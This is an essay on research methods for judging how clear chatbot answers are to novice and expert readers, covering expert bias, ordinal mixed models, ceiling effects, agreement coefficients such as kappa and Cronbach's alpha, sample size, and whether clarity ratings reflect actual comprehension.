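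Contrary to what Schott and colleagues expected, experts did not prefer the chatbot that gave only technical specifications. When the chatbot added both labels and explanations, agreement that it gave the right amount of information rose from 3.10 to 3.91 among novices and from 3.26 to 3.96 among experts. The researchers conclude that the additions helped novices and made no significant difference to experts. But the increases of 0.81 and 0.70 are almost the same size, and a statistically significant increase in only one group does not show that the groups reacted differently.

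Novices and experts differed more clearly in how much they felt they had learned, which rose by 1.11 points among novices and 0.33 among experts. This is unsurprising, since experts had less to learn. The result is also limited to very short additions, usually a sentence for each laptop part. Experts can easily skip a sentence, but they may be less patient with a chatbot that begins every answer with several paragraphs of background.

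### The curse of knowledge

People who know something find it hard to imagine not knowing it. The economists Colin Camerer, George Loewenstein and Martin Weber named this the curse of knowledge in a 1989 paper. In their experiment, people who had seen companies' actual earnings guessed what people without that information had forecast. Their guesses were biased towards the actual earnings.

This implies that experts who rate clarity will overestimate how easily novices can follow a text. The error should be greatest when an answer skips a step or uses a term that experts no longer notice is technical. Two possible examples are the paediatricians' high comprehensibility scores for answers about childhood illness and the laptop experts' liking for the "mid-range" labels. Neither case is proof, and the laptop experts were rating how helpful the labels were to themselves.

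The two effects can also pull an expert's score in opposite directions. A doctor may give a patient leaflet a lower score for explaining the obvious, or a higher score because the doctor doesn't notice its gaps. Researchers therefore cannot estimate patients' scores by subtracting a fixed amount from experts' scores.

To measure how well experts can stand in for novices, researchers can ask experts to predict the average novice rating of each answer, then collect novice ratings on a sample of the same answers. If experts predict 4.2 and novices give 3.4, the experts overestimate by 0.8 points. Experts whose predictions are too high may still be useful for choosing between two drafts if they rank the answers in the same order as novices do.

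### Answers written for the reader's level

If readers with different levels of knowledge need different texts, they should be most satisfied with answers written for their own level. Two studies of chatbot users reached partly different conclusions about this.

Palta and colleagues analysed 25,033 Copilot conversations from June 2024. GPT-4 Turbo labelled the expertise of both the user and Copilot's replies, and a separate AI-based method estimated the user's satisfaction on a scale from −100 to 100. GPT-4 Turbo classed 64% of users as novices, and Copilot's replies as proficient or expert in 77% of conversations. Satisfaction tended to be higher with these more expert replies, whatever the user's level. When the user appeared to know more than Copilot, satisfaction dropped, and it was negative even at a gap of one level. This relationship explained about 11% of the variation in satisfaction.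 It was negligible for simple tasks, with a correlation of −0.04, and stronger for complex ones, at −0.29.

The study doesn't show that novices understand expert-level answers, because no user in it rated anything and people can be satisfied with an impressive answer they only half follow. The direction of causation is also unclear, as Palta and colleagues acknowledge. A reply may have received both a low expertise label and a low satisfaction score because it failed to help. The labels offer some support for this explanation, since the model classed 17% of the replies as novice and only 2% as intermediate, which is an odd pattern for a single product.

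Users also wrote more when Copilot's level matched their own. The researchers treat word count as a sign of engagement, but people may also write more because they need to ask again.

The *ExPerT* study has the advantage of using ratings from people. For each question, students rated a general answer and one written for the level of expertise they had just stated. Average satisfaction was 3.71 out of 5 for the general answers and 4.36 for the tailored ones. In a follow-up, 16 of the students rated new answers to their old questions. Tailoring raised average satisfaction from 3.60 to 4.08 on questions where students had called themselves novices, and from 3.52 to 4.28 where they had called themselves experts, though the expert averages cover only 25 questions.

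This is better evidence that novices prefer answers written for novices, because the researchers deliberately changed the text and readers could compare the versions. However, the students may have recognised which version was meant for them, and they rated satisfaction rather than clarity. Researchers could study clarity with the same design by asking a different question.

### What experts prefer

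Experts are the natural judges when a subject has no single right answer. Salinas and colleagues tested this in law. Sixteen professors from 14 US law schools wrote short answers to 40 questions like those first-year students ask. Two Google systems, Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM, answered the same questions and were told to aim for about 90 words, roughly the length of a typical professor's answer.

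In August 2025 the professors made 2,918 comparisons between pairs of answers without knowing who had written them, each time choosing the one they would rather give a student. They chose the AI's answer over a colleague's about 75% of the time, and each professor chose it in at least 56% of cases. On average, they flagged 12.1% of their colleagues' answers as harmful to learning, compared with 3.5% of the AI's.

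To find out how much of this was due to style, the researchers measured seven features of each text, including its length, structure and reading ease. They then used the differences in these features to predict which of two answers a professor would choose. Length had the strongest effect. If two answers were otherwise equally likely to win, one that was a standard deviation longer would have won about 65% of the time.

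The AI won more often than these features predicted, so they explained only part of its advantage. Salinas and colleagues don't give a single percentage for the share due to style. They suggest that better content explains at least some of the rest, which is plausible. But seven features that a computer can count don't capture everything about how a text reads, so some of the rest could also be due to style.

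The professors also tended to choose answers that a standard formula rated as harder to read, even though they were choosing for beginners. An answer that was one standard deviation easier to read than the alternative had about a 43% chance of being chosen, rather than 50%. Harder answers may have contained more law, or the professors may have underestimated how hard students would find them. No students took part, though they could help show which explanation is right.

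The study also looked at whether the professors shared a standard. When two or more of them judged the same pair of answers, they agreed about 65% to 77% of the time, depending on the type of question. Salinas and colleagues point out that this is higher than the minimum agreement a common preference for AI would produce.

That is a weak test, however. On questions about hypothetical cases, the professors chose Gemini 74% of the time. Two professors who each chose Gemini in a random 74% of cases would agree about 62% of the time, and the real professors agreed about 65% of the time. The 77% agreement on policy questions is better evidence of a shared standard. The professors were also volunteers, 16 of the 60 the researchers invited, and a disproportionate number taught at top law schools.

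### When experts disagree

Evaluators who share a profession and a detailed scoring guide can still disagree. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three certified psychiatrists rate 360 answers from four language models to invented messages about mental health. The psychiatrists spent 90 minutes discussing the scales and practising, then scored every answer from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, including correctness, empathy and potential harm.

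The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, the share of variation in scores that comes from real differences between the answers rather than from the raters or random error. Under a common guideline, values below 0.40 are poor. The psychiatrists' results ranged from 0.087 for "boundaries" (how clear an answer is about the limits of AI) to 0.295 for "active listening". Averaging the three psychiatrists' scores raised these figures to 0.22 and 0.56. Reaching 0.75 would take about eight psychiatrists for active listening and 32 for boundaries, by the standard formula for averages.

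Two psychiatrists applied different standards to the boundaries score, and even a larger panel would not settle what the score means. One gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2, and explained in an interview that an answer deserved a high score only if it included an explicit statement that it came from an AI and not a professional. The other was satisfied if an answer suggested professional help and wasn't presented as therapy. Of the 170 answers that the second psychiatrist gave a 4, the first gave 163 a 2, and the average of 3 for those answers represents neither view.

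Jafari and colleagues doubt that more training or discussion would help the three psychiatrists agree, because they have different clinical philosophies. But a survey could reduce some of the disagreement by asking separately whether an answer states that it comes from an AI and whether it should. The first is a question of fact, so all three could probably agree on it.

Experts tended to disagree most on topics where mistakes are most dangerous, so a single expert's opinion is least dependable there. The mean absolute deviation, which measures how far apart the scores were, was 0.602 for answers about hallucinations and 0.598 for answers about suicidal thoughts, but 0.461 for answers about ADHD. These differences are small on a five-point scale.

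The study also shows how a scale can cause confusion. In its scoring guide for harm, 1 means death or irreversible harm is likely and 5 means no foreseeable harm. The analysis treats high scores as more harm and concludes that the strictest psychiatrist saw the most danger. If that psychiatrist followed the guide, the scores of 4.73 and 4.78 mean almost no foreseeable harm. Printing the verbal labels in the results as well as in the survey would avoid this confusion.

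The study shows that researchers shouldn't treat one expert's scores as the correct ones. It doesn't show that experts disagree about what is clear, because clarity wasn't one of the eight qualities. When researchers use a small expert panel, they should report each member's average so that readers can see whether the experts agreed or the overall score averages out their differences.

### Groups too small to compare

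Many studies with novices and experts are too small to show a difference between the two groups. In *Litmus (Re)Agent*, each group had four people. The participants predicted how well language models would write code when given instructions in languages such as Hindi or Swahili. They answered five questions with ordinary chatbots and five with the paper's new system, and rated how clearly they could trace and explain the reasoning behind their predictions.

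The novices' average interpretability rating rose by 0.8 points with the new system, and the experts' by 0.5. The paper concludes that novices benefited more overall. But in a group of four, a one-point increase from one person raises the average by 0.25, so nearly the whole difference between the groups could come from one participant. On another item, about how well the reasons supported the prediction, the experts gained slightly more than the novices, 1.1 points to 0.9.

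Any difference between the groups would have been hard to establish with only four people in each. There are only 70 ways to divide eight people into two groups of four. In a standard two-sided test based on ranks, the result is significant at the usual 5% level only if every member of one group scores higher than every member of the other, which gives a *p*-value of 2/70, or 0.029. If just one novice and one expert are out of order, the *p*-value rises to 4/70, or 0.057.

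The two sets of questions also covered different models and languages, so one set may have been easier. Two experts didn't finish, and the expert group ranged from researchers with one to three years of experience to a faculty member with more than five. The study is useful as a trial of the system, and participants' comments may help improve it, but the study can't show how novices and experts differ.

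### The evidence on intermediates

There is very little evidence about intermediate evaluators. The laptop study and *Litmus (Re)Agent* used only novices and experts, and the studies of law professors and psychiatrists used only experts. The Copilot study classed about 17% of users as intermediate, but a model assigned the labels and nobody asked those users for a rating.

The most direct evidence is from the follow-up to the *ExPerT* study, where students rated themselves intermediate for 90 questions. Their satisfaction was 3.66 with general answers and 3.67 with tailored ones, while at every other level it rose by at least 0.3 points. General answers may already suit intermediate students, or the result may be chance, since the 90 questions came from at most 16 students. When the system inferred the level from students' wording and typing patterns instead of using their own ratings, the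 intermediate score was 3.83. In the larger first round, tailored answers did better at every level, including intermediate. Both rounds measured satisfaction, so they don't provide direct evidence about clarity.

Intermediate evaluators may know enough vocabulary to follow a fluent answer but too little about the subject to notice that it is wrong. If so, they could be more easily misled than novices who know their limits and choose "I cannot judge". This is only a hypothesis, and testing it would require answers with known errors.

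Intermediate evaluators also differ in what they know. If two people each get four of eight test questions right, one may know only the anatomy of the bowel and the other only the treatments for cancer. Their average clarity rating could hide that each had trouble understanding a different half of the answer.

A study that draws conclusions about intermediates should define them with a test, recruit them in the same numbers as novices and experts, and report which questions they got right. Researchers with no particular question about intermediates don't need a separate group. They can recruit people across the whole range of knowledge and use the test scores directly.

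## Analysing the ratings

Researchers usually average the ratings, compare the averages and calculate how much the raters agreed. All three steps can mislead, especially when a few people have rated many answers and most of the ratings are high.

### Why an average can mislead

If a reader rates one answer 4 and another 3, we know that the reader found the first clearer, but not how much clearer. As Syiem and Velloso (2026) point out in *Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions*, researchers could replace the numbers 1 to 5 with the letters A to E without losing any information. Readers may readily give a 4 instead of a 3 but save 5 for exceptional answers, which would make the step from 4 to 5 larger than the others.

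Averaging the ratings treats every step on the scale as equal, and this assumption can determine which answer scores higher. Suppose four readers all give answer A a 4, and give answer B two 5s, a 3 and a 2. A wins by 4.0 to 3.75. But if these readers consider the step from 4 to 5 three times as large as the other steps, a 5 should count as 7, and B wins by 4.75 to 4.0. The ratings alone are not enough to determine which calculation is right. *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* (2022) describes the same problem formally for systems that generate text.

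Averages also hide low scores. In the colorectal-screening study by Maida and colleagues, the specialists' comprehensibility ratings averaged 4.3, with a standard deviation of 1.0. Those figures would fit a set of ratings with 60% 5s, 20% 4s, 12% 3s, 6% 2s and 2% 1s. One rating in five would be a 3 or lower, which matters to patients.

*Analyzing ordinal data with metric models* (Liddell and Kruschke, 2018) showed that treating ratings as evenly spaced can produce false differences, miss real ones and even reverse the order of two groups. *Ordinal Regression Models in Psychology* (Bürkner and Vuorre, 2019) traces these errors to three causes: unequal steps between ratings, ratings that pile up at one end, and underlying opinions that vary more in one group than in another.

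Syiem and Velloso reviewed 94 papers from a leading 2024 conference on human-computer interaction and found that 319 of 527 statistical tests on ordinal data still assumed even spacing between the points on the scale. Some researchers do this knowingly. *Artificial Intelligence as a Support Tool for Preoperative Patient Education in Anesthesiology* (2026), for example, applies a statistical model that assumes even spacing to five-point ratings of five chatbots.

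The choice of statistical method often makes little difference. Syiem and Velloso reanalysed a virtual-reality experiment whose original analysis showed no differences between four ways of learning on nine ratings of workload. Using an ordinal model, which treats ratings as ordered categories, they found two significant differences (*p* = 0.019 and 0.037). But comparing three of the ways of learning with the fourth on nine ratings takes 27 tests, and chance alone would produce one or two significant results at the 5% level. An ordinal model is most useful when ratings cluster near one end of the scale, as clarity ratings often do.

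### A model for repeated ratings

The best general tool is a cumulative-link mixed model. It assumes that each reader has an inner sense of how easy an answer was to understand, and that four thresholds divide this sense into five ratings. A reader gives a 1 if their sense of ease falls below the first threshold, a 2 if it falls between the first and second, and so on. The model estimates the thresholds from the data, so the gaps between them don't have to be equal.

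Suppose the sense of ease follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If 10% of the ratings are 1s, the first threshold is at −1.28, because 10% of the curve lies below that point. If another 15% are 2s, the second is at −0.67, with 25% below it. If 25% are 3s, 30% are 4s and 20% are 5s, the last two thresholds are at 0 and 0.84. A clearer system that moves the curve up by 0.5 would reduce the 1s from 10% to 4% and increase the 5s from 20% to 37%. Fitting the model reverses this calculation, estimating the thresholds and the shift together from the ratings.

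For a study that compares two systems using novices and experts, the formula is:

P(rating ≤ *k*) = F(τ*ₖ* − ease)

ease = β₁ × system + β₂ × expertise + β₃ × system × expertise + reader + question

The probability that a reader gives a rating of *k* or lower depends on how far threshold τ*ₖ* lies above the model's predicted ease. The function F converts this distance into a probability, using either the bell curve or the similar logistic curve.

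If "system" is 0 for A and 1 for B, and "expertise" is 0 for novices and 1 for experts, then β₁ is B's advantage over A among novices. β₂ is how much easier experts find A than novices do. β₃, the interaction, is how much larger B's advantage is among experts than among novices, so B's advantage among experts is β₁ + β₃. A knowledge-test score can replace the novice and expert groups.

The last two terms account for repeated ratings by the same reader and of answers to the same question. The "reader" term accounts for some people rating more generously than others, and the "question" term accounts for some questions having answers that are easier to understand. If each system answers the same question several times, the statistical model also needs a term for the individual answer. *Physiological relevance and generation-level stability* (2026), in which experts rated swimming warm-up plans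 written by four language models, includes such a term for each generated version.

Leaving out these terms can cause serious errors, as Steen and Markert (2021) found in *How to Evaluate a Summarizer*. They had 60 people rate computer-written and human-written summaries of 100 news articles, then used a model of those ratings to simulate studies in which all the systems were equally good. When the same three people rated every summary, ordinary tests found a significant difference in about 40% of the simulated studies, instead of the intended 5%. If two of the three raters happen to like one system's style, their preference affects 200 ratings, which these tests count as separate pieces of evidence.

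Allowing for generosity doesn't fully solve this, because raters also differ in which system they prefer. Steen and Markert therefore let each rater's preference vary, along with each system's performance on each article. In R, a free statistics program, the equivalent model for clarity ratings is:

rating ~ system * expertise + (1 + system | reader) + (1 + system | question)

A simpler option is to average each reader's ratings within each category before testing. In *Expert Evaluation of the Perceived Accuracy, Relevance, and Safety*, Martini, Schluessel and colleagues (2026) had ten geriatricians rate 50 ChatGPT answers, then compared diseases using one average per doctor per disease. This avoids counting each doctor's taste many times, but it still averages the ratings and treats the 50 questions as the only ones of interest.

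Researchers who use the logistic curve usually report results as odds ratios. If half of system A's ratings are 4 or 5, the odds of a high rating are 1 to 1. An odds ratio of 2 for system B means its odds are 2 to 1, so about 67% of its ratings are high. Odds ratios are easy to misread. Syiem and Velloso suggest describing an odds ratio of 0.303 as "70% less likely", but if the starting probability is 50%, it falls to 23%, a drop of just over half. Reporting the predicted share of each rating avoids the problem.

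*Communication Styles and Reader Preferences of LLM- and Human-authored COVID-19 Information Explanations* (Zhou, Venkatachalam and colleagues, 2025) used this kind of model with ordinary readers. Ninety-nine people compared pairs of articles about false COVID-19 claims, one by professional fact-checkers and one by a language model, without knowing that AI was involved. They judged the AI's article clearer in 308 of 495 comparisons and more persuasive in 306.

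The odds ratio for each step up in education was 1.15 for clarity, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.94 to 1.41, so education may have made no difference or a moderate one. The model also included two formulas for reading difficulty, whose odds ratios of 0.66 and 1.41 point in opposite directions. Because the formulas measure such similar things, their effects are hard to separate, and neither odds ratio means much by itself.

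The interaction term can also be useful for comparing human and AI raters. In *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (2025), human experts and four AI evaluators rated simulated counselling sessions. On all five outcomes, the differences between the AI counsellors depended on the rater.

The basic model assumes that changing the system shifts the whole curve without changing its spread. A system that gets both more 1s and more 5s than another breaks this assumption, because its answers vary more in clarity. Researchers should check the share of each rating for this pattern and, if they find it, let the spread differ between systems.

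### Ceiling effects

A ceiling effect occurs when ratings crowd at the top of the scale and hide real differences. *Evaluation of ChatGPT as a Counselling Tool for Italian-Speaking MASLD Patients* (Pugliese, Polverini and colleagues, 2024) provides a good example. In October 2023, the researchers asked an older model, ChatGPT-3.5, 15 questions in Italian about MASLD, a common disease in which fat builds up in the liver. Thirteen specialists rated the answers' comprehensibility from 1 (difficult) to 3 (easy). The average was 2.91, so at least nine in ten ratings were 3s.

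Comprehensibility ratings did not differ significantly between the four senior and nine junior experts. But so many ratings were at the maximum of 3 that the scale could hardly have shown a difference. Even without this ceiling, a non-significant result from 13 people wouldn't prove that the groups agreed. The six-point accuracy scale left more room for differences, and senior experts averaged 4.23 on it while junior experts averaged 4.72. That gap wasn't significant either, though it could well be real. The junior experts were published liver researchers too, so the comparison provides no evidence about novices.

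The only rater who wasn't a doctor came from a liver patients' association and gave every answer a 3 for clarity. Answers didn't have to be accurate to get high clarity scores. Six experts rated the answer on how to tell whether the disease is improving at 3 or less out of 6 for accuracy, but five of them still found it easy to understand.

The same problem affects comparisons between studies. In *Assessment of ChatGPT-generated medical Arabic responses*, Alqahtani, AlAhmed and colleagues (2025) had ten Saudi specialists rate Arabic answers to the questions used in an earlier English study. Comprehensibility averaged 2.74, compared with 2.87 in the English study, and they concluded that language hadn't affected the quality of the advice. But the Arabic answers fell short of the maximum of 3 by 0.26, twice as much as the English ones. Different people rated the two sets of answers, so the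 difference could be due to the language or the raters.

No statistical model can recover differences among readers who chose 3, the top rating, because those who found an answer fairly easy and those who found it effortless gave the same score. Researchers can pilot the survey and add more points to the scale if nearly everyone picks the top one. They can also put a few deliberately obscure answers at the end. If those score highly too, the raters aren't making distinctions, but if they score badly, the other answers may all be clear.

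Asking people to rank answers improves agreement only if the answers differ in the quality being judged. In Steen and Markert's study, most summaries got the top score for avoiding repetition. Agreement was lower when people ranked summaries for repetition (0.18) than when they scored them (0.27), probably because they had to order summaries that were equally good. Coherence varied more, and agreement was higher with ranking (0.43) than with scoring (0.22).

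### When near-unanimous raters seem to disagree

Pugliese and colleagues also report a Fleiss' kappa of −0.010 for comprehensibility, which they describe as poor agreement. The formula for this agreement coefficient is:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

It is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance-level agreement, and negative for agreement below chance. A small invented example shows why experts who nearly all gave the same score could still agree no better than chance.

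Three raters each score 20 answers on a scale from 1 to 3. Of their 60 ratings, 57 are 3s and three are 2s, and each 2 is for a different answer. All three raters therefore agree on 17 answers. On each of the other three, only one of the three possible pairs of raters agrees. Observed agreement is therefore (17 + 3 × ⅓) ÷ 20, or 0.90.

Chance agreement is the probability that two ratings drawn at random from this mixture match, which is 0.95² + 0.05², or 0.905. Kappa is (0.90 − 0.905) ÷ (1 − 0.905), or about −0.05. If two of the 2s had been given to the same answer, kappa would have been 0.30, and if all three had, it would have been 1. The percentage of 3s is the same in all three cases, so kappa differs only because of how the 2s are distributed across answers.

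A kappa near zero in the liver study therefore means that the experts who gave lower scores didn't single out the same answers, not that the experts held opposing views. If each expert had given a 2 to a random 9% of the answers, about four of the 15 would still have got unanimous 3s (15 × 0.91¹³ ≈ 4.4). Four answers did, and the paper cites this as a sign of high comprehensibility, but there is no good reason to think those four were clearer than the rest.

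Low agreement can also reflect real differences of opinion, as it did among the psychiatrists studied by Jafari and colleagues. To distinguish the two cases, researchers should report the share of each rating and the observed agreement alongside any coefficient. They should also choose a coefficient that suits the question:

| Coefficient | What it measures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| **Observed agreement** | How often two raters give the same score | High whenever nearly everyone uses one score |
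| **Fleiss' kappa** | Exact agreement beyond chance | Unstable at a ceiling, and counts 1 against 3 as no worse than 2 against 3 |
| **Krippendorff's alpha (ordinal)** | Agreement beyond chance, with larger penalties for larger gaps | Also unstable at a ceiling |
| **Intraclass correlation (absolute agreement)** | How much of the variation comes from real differences between answers | Low when all the answers are about equally clear |
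| **Kendall's W** | Whether raters put the answers in the same order | Ignores differences in strictness |

*Beyond correlation* (2024) recommends measures like the ordinal version of Krippendorff's alpha for Likert ratings because they count close scores as partial agreement. Kendall's W measures only whether raters rank the answers in the same order. If one rater scores three answers 5, 4 and 3 and another scores them 3, 2 and 1, W is 1, its maximum, although the raters give no answer the same score. Martini and colleagues report W values from 0.27 to 0.62 and rightly describe them as agreement on the order of the answers.

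Raters can disagree about individual answers and still reliably identify the better system. In Steen and Markert's study, agreement on the coherence of individual summaries was only 0.22. But when the researchers repeatedly split the data into halves with different raters and articles, the average scores of the five summary sources correlated at 0.96 between halves. Low agreement on single answers is therefore a serious problem for a study that judges each answer, but less of one for a large study that compares systems.

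### Why Cronbach's alpha doesn't measure agreement

Maida and colleagues report a Cronbach's alpha of 0.9 and call it "excellent internal consistency among expert ratings". Psychologists normally use this coefficient to check whether scores on the items of a questionnaire rise and fall together, so that adding them up makes sense. Applied to raters, it shows whether their scores rise and fall together. Two raters who gave three answers 5, 4, 3 and 3, 2, 1 would have an alpha of 1, even though their scores differ by two points on every answer.

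Alpha also rises as a panel grows. If the scores of *n* raters vary by similar amounts and have an average correlation of *r*, then:

alpha = *n* × *r* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

Five raters reach a Cronbach's alpha of 0.9 if the average correlation between them is 0.64, but with 20 raters an average of 0.31 is enough. A large panel can therefore have an excellent alpha even if its members often disagree.

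It is also unclear what alpha measured in the colorectal study. The methods section describes it as the consistency of "the scale", which could mean the three criteria of accuracy, completeness and comprehensibility. In that case, a value of 0.9 would mean that experts tended to give an answer similar scores on all three, perhaps because of a halo effect. An intraclass correlation for absolute agreement, calculated separately for each criterion, would have shown how closely the five specialists agreed.

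### How the panel can decide the winner

The mix of novices and experts matters when comparing systems, as it does when comparing brief and expanded answers. The table shows invented results for two models, as the share of ratings at each point of the scale.

| Model and group | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A, novices** | 0% | 2% | 5% | 24% | 69% | 4.6 |
| **A, experts** | 15% | 30% | 25% | 20% | 10% | 2.8 |
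| **B, novices** | 2% | 5% | 13% | 31% | 49% | 4.2 |
| **B, experts** | 3% | 7% | 20% | 37% | 33% | 3.9 |

The share of novices on the panel can determine whether A or B gets the higher average rating, even if no reader changes a rating. If 80% of the panel are novices, A averages 4.24 and B averages 4.14. If half are novices, A averages 3.70 and B averages 4.05. The averages are equal when novices make up about 73% of the panel. A claim such as "users found A clearer" may therefore reflect only who was easiest to recruit.

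If researchers need one overall figure, they should weight each group's average by its share of the system's intended users. For a chatbot whose users are 95% novices, A would score 4.51 and B 4.19. Researchers should still find out why experts gave A an average of 2.8. The basic explanations may have bored them, or they may have struggled to follow the answers because the reasoning didn't make sense.

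*Evaluating the role of large language models in supporting patient education* fits separate models to physicians' and physicists' ratings of answers about radiology, which doesn't test whether the two groups differ. The interaction term in a joint model tests this, as long as both groups rate the same answers for the same quality.

A ceiling can create an apparent interaction. Suppose a new system makes answers easier by 0.5 for everyone, with the same thresholds as in the earlier example. The share of 5s rises from 20% to 37% among experts who start at 0, but only from 88% to 95% among novices who start at 2, already near the top. The experts seem to gain more than twice as much, although the improvement in ease is the same for both groups. Researchers should therefore report both the interaction from the model and the predicted shares of each rating.

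### How many raters and questions

Panels of five or fewer raters are common but too small for most comparisons. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card et al., 2020) simulated studies with three raters and 100 items. With typical variation between raters, such studies were unlikely to detect a difference smaller than a fifth of the scale's range, or 0.8 points on a scale from 1 to 5. Even when raters varied little, detecting a difference of 0.2 points took at least ten ratings for each of 100 items.

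How researchers distribute the ratings also matters. Steen and Markert found that, with a fixed number of ratings, giving each rater different articles was better for comparing systems than having several people rate the same ones. To collect 600 ratings, for example, researchers could have three readers rate two systems' answers to the same 100 questions, or have 30 readers each rate both systems' answers to a different set of ten questions, covering 300 in all. Results from the second design generalise better to other readers and questions. To measure agreement as well, researchers can add a small set of answers that everyone rates.

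Comparing novices with experts takes many more readers than comparing two systems overall. Suppose each reader rates both systems, and the difference between a reader's two average scores has a standard deviation of one point across readers. Detecting an overall difference of 0.5 points with 80% probability takes about 32 readers. Detecting that the difference is 0.5 points larger in one group than in the other takes about 63 readers per group, or 126 in total. This is about four times as many because the study estimates each group's difference from only half the readers, then subtracts one estimate from the other.

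Adding readers can't make up for having too few questions. A study with 15 questions about one liver disease could use 1,000 readers and still reveal little about how clearly a chatbot explains other diseases. Before collecting data, researchers can simulate ratings from the statistical model they plan to use and see how often the analysis detects the smallest difference they care about.

### What to report for each group

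Readers of a study often can't tell how many people produced its ratings. Steen and Markert reviewed 95 human evaluations of summaries and found that only 26 fully described how raters were assigned to texts. A study that reports three ratings for each of 100 summaries could have used three raters or 300, and these two designs would warrant very different levels of confidence in the results.

For novices, experts and any group in between, a study should report:

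- the number of readers, questions and ratings, and how many answers each person rated
- the share of each rating for each system, and the share of "cannot judge" responses if the survey offered that option
- the difference between systems with a confidence interval, and the interaction with expertise
- observed agreement and a suitable coefficient, calculated within the group
- each rater's average, if the group is small.

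Researchers should also publish the individual ratings with anonymous codes for readers and questions. Others can then fit a different model or recalculate the averages for a different mix of novices and experts.

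## Whether readers who find an answer clear have understood it

Careful analysis can show that readers rated one system's answers clearer than another's, but not that they understood them better. Psychologists have found that people are poor judges of how well they understand everyday devices and texts they have just read. Recent studies of AI-written text that collected ratings and test scores from the same people have had mixed results.

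### The illusion of explanatory depth

In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil reported that people overestimate how deeply they understand the way things work, and named this the illusion of explanatory depth. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their procedure. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale from examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, then rated how well they understood 48 items, such as zippers and can openers. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of how four of the items work, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. Participants rated their understanding of an item lower after trying to explain it.

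People overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts such as national capitals, of film plots, or of procedures such as cooking pasta. This makes sense because people notice at once when they can't name a capital, but they may use zippers every day without ever checking whether they know how the teeth lock. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that people asked how a device works may consider only the easier question of whether they can operate it.

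Someone rating a chatbot's answer could likewise judge how smoothly it read (its processing fluency) instead of whether they could explain it. Answers about why a disease develops or why a program crashes are especially susceptible to this mistake because they describe mechanisms.

*Broad effects of shallow understanding* reports three preregistered studies in which people who had tried to explain one thing, such as a zipper, also lowered their ratings of how well they understood unrelated things, such as how snow forms. This challenges the usual account of the illusion, which is that trying to explain something reveals the gaps in a person's knowledge of it. Explaining may instead make people more modest in general without showing them exactly what they don't know. If so, asking raters to explain an answer before they rate it would lower the scores but might not make them better at telling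 which answers they understood.

### How well readers predict their test scores

Rozenblit and Keil's participants were judging things they already felt they knew. Research on metacomprehension, or judging one's own comprehension of a text, is closer to a survey about chatbot answers. *Teachers' monitoring of students' text comprehension* outlines the typical experiment. Participants read several texts, rate their comprehension of each, for example on a five-point scale, and then take a test. For each participant, the researchers calculate how well the ratings match the scores, usually with a correlation called gamma:

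gamma = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ (pairs in the same order + pairs in the opposite order)

Suppose a reader rates three texts 5, 4 and 3, and correctly answers two, three and one questions about them, respectively. The ratings and scores put two of the three pairs of texts in the same order and one in the opposite order, so gamma is (2 − 1) ÷ 3, or 0.33.

*How accurately can learners discriminate their comprehension of texts?* (Prinz, Golke and Wittwer, 2020) combined 94 studies covering 145 groups of learners and found a mean correlation of 0.24 (95% confidence interval 0.21 to 0.26) between learners' ratings of their comprehension and their test scores. At that correlation, when a reader rates two texts differently and scores differently on them, the higher-rated text also has the higher score about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Prinz and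 colleagues call this accuracy "only moderate". *Mind the Gap Between Comprehension and Metacomprehension* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) describes learners as "strikingly poor" at monitoring their comprehension, which seems more accurate.

These correlations measure relative accuracy, which *Cross-linguistic effects of pre-reading prediction, cue encoding, and retrieval interval* distinguishes from absolute accuracy. A reader who expects to score 90%, 80% and 70% on three texts but gets 60%, 50% and 40% has perfect relative accuracy, because the order is right, but poor absolute accuracy, because every prediction is 30 points too high. Relative accuracy matters for deciding which of two answers is clearer, while absolute accuracy matters for claims like the colorectal-screening study's that patients found 95% of answers understandable.

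When readers judge their own understanding, they also seem to judge how much they remember more than how well they can reason from what they read. *The effects of comprehension-test expectancies on metacomprehension accuracy* (Griffin, Wiley and Thiede) found that readers' judgments predicted their performance on memory questions better than on inference questions, unless they were told to expect a comprehension test. Someone who remembers that a positive stool test leads to a colonoscopy may feel that they understood the answer, yet be unable to work out what a negative test leaves uncertain.

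Readers can judge their own comprehension more accurately with help. *Teachers' monitoring of students' text comprehension* cites an experiment in which adults listed keywords some time after reading and only then rated their comprehension. The accuracy of their ratings, measured by gamma, was about 0.70, compared with 0.27 without this help. The delay matters, probably because readers can no longer rely on their fresh memory of the wording. Most surveys of chatbot answers collect ratings immediately after reading, when that memory is strongest. Adding a delay and a keyword task would take about as long as giving a short test, which measures understanding more directly.

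### Similar ratings but different scores

Guo, Sohn and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM-generated plain language summaries truly understandable?*, compared ratings with test scores on a larger scale than most studies of AI-written text. They used 50 biomedical abstracts, each with a human-written plain-language summary. GPT-4 wrote six more summaries of each abstract. One had no special aim, four each aimed for one quality (simplicity, informativeness, coherence or faithfulness to the source), and one aimed for all four.

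The readers were 150 US residents recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and paid $1 per summary. The researchers collected five sets of responses for each of the 350 summaries, 1,750 in total, and kept the 1,346 that were complete.

The workers read a summary and answered three multiple-choice questions about the study's motivation, methods and main results. They then rated from 1 to 5 how easy the summary was to understand and how well organised it was. Next, the summary disappeared and they wrote down everything they remembered. Finally, they saw the summary beside the original abstract and rated how much it captured, how accurate it was and whether it added helpful background.

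No GPT-4 version had a significantly higher rating than the human summaries on any quality, and only one had a significantly lower rating, for background. The version meant to be simple had the lowest simplicity rating. Yet people who read the human summaries did significantly better on the multiple-choice questions, though recall didn't differ significantly.

Three standard readability formulas scored every GPT-4 version as easier to read than the human one. Researchers using only the formulas would have chosen GPT-4, those using the ratings would have judged the two equal, and those using the multiple-choice test would have chosen the human summaries.

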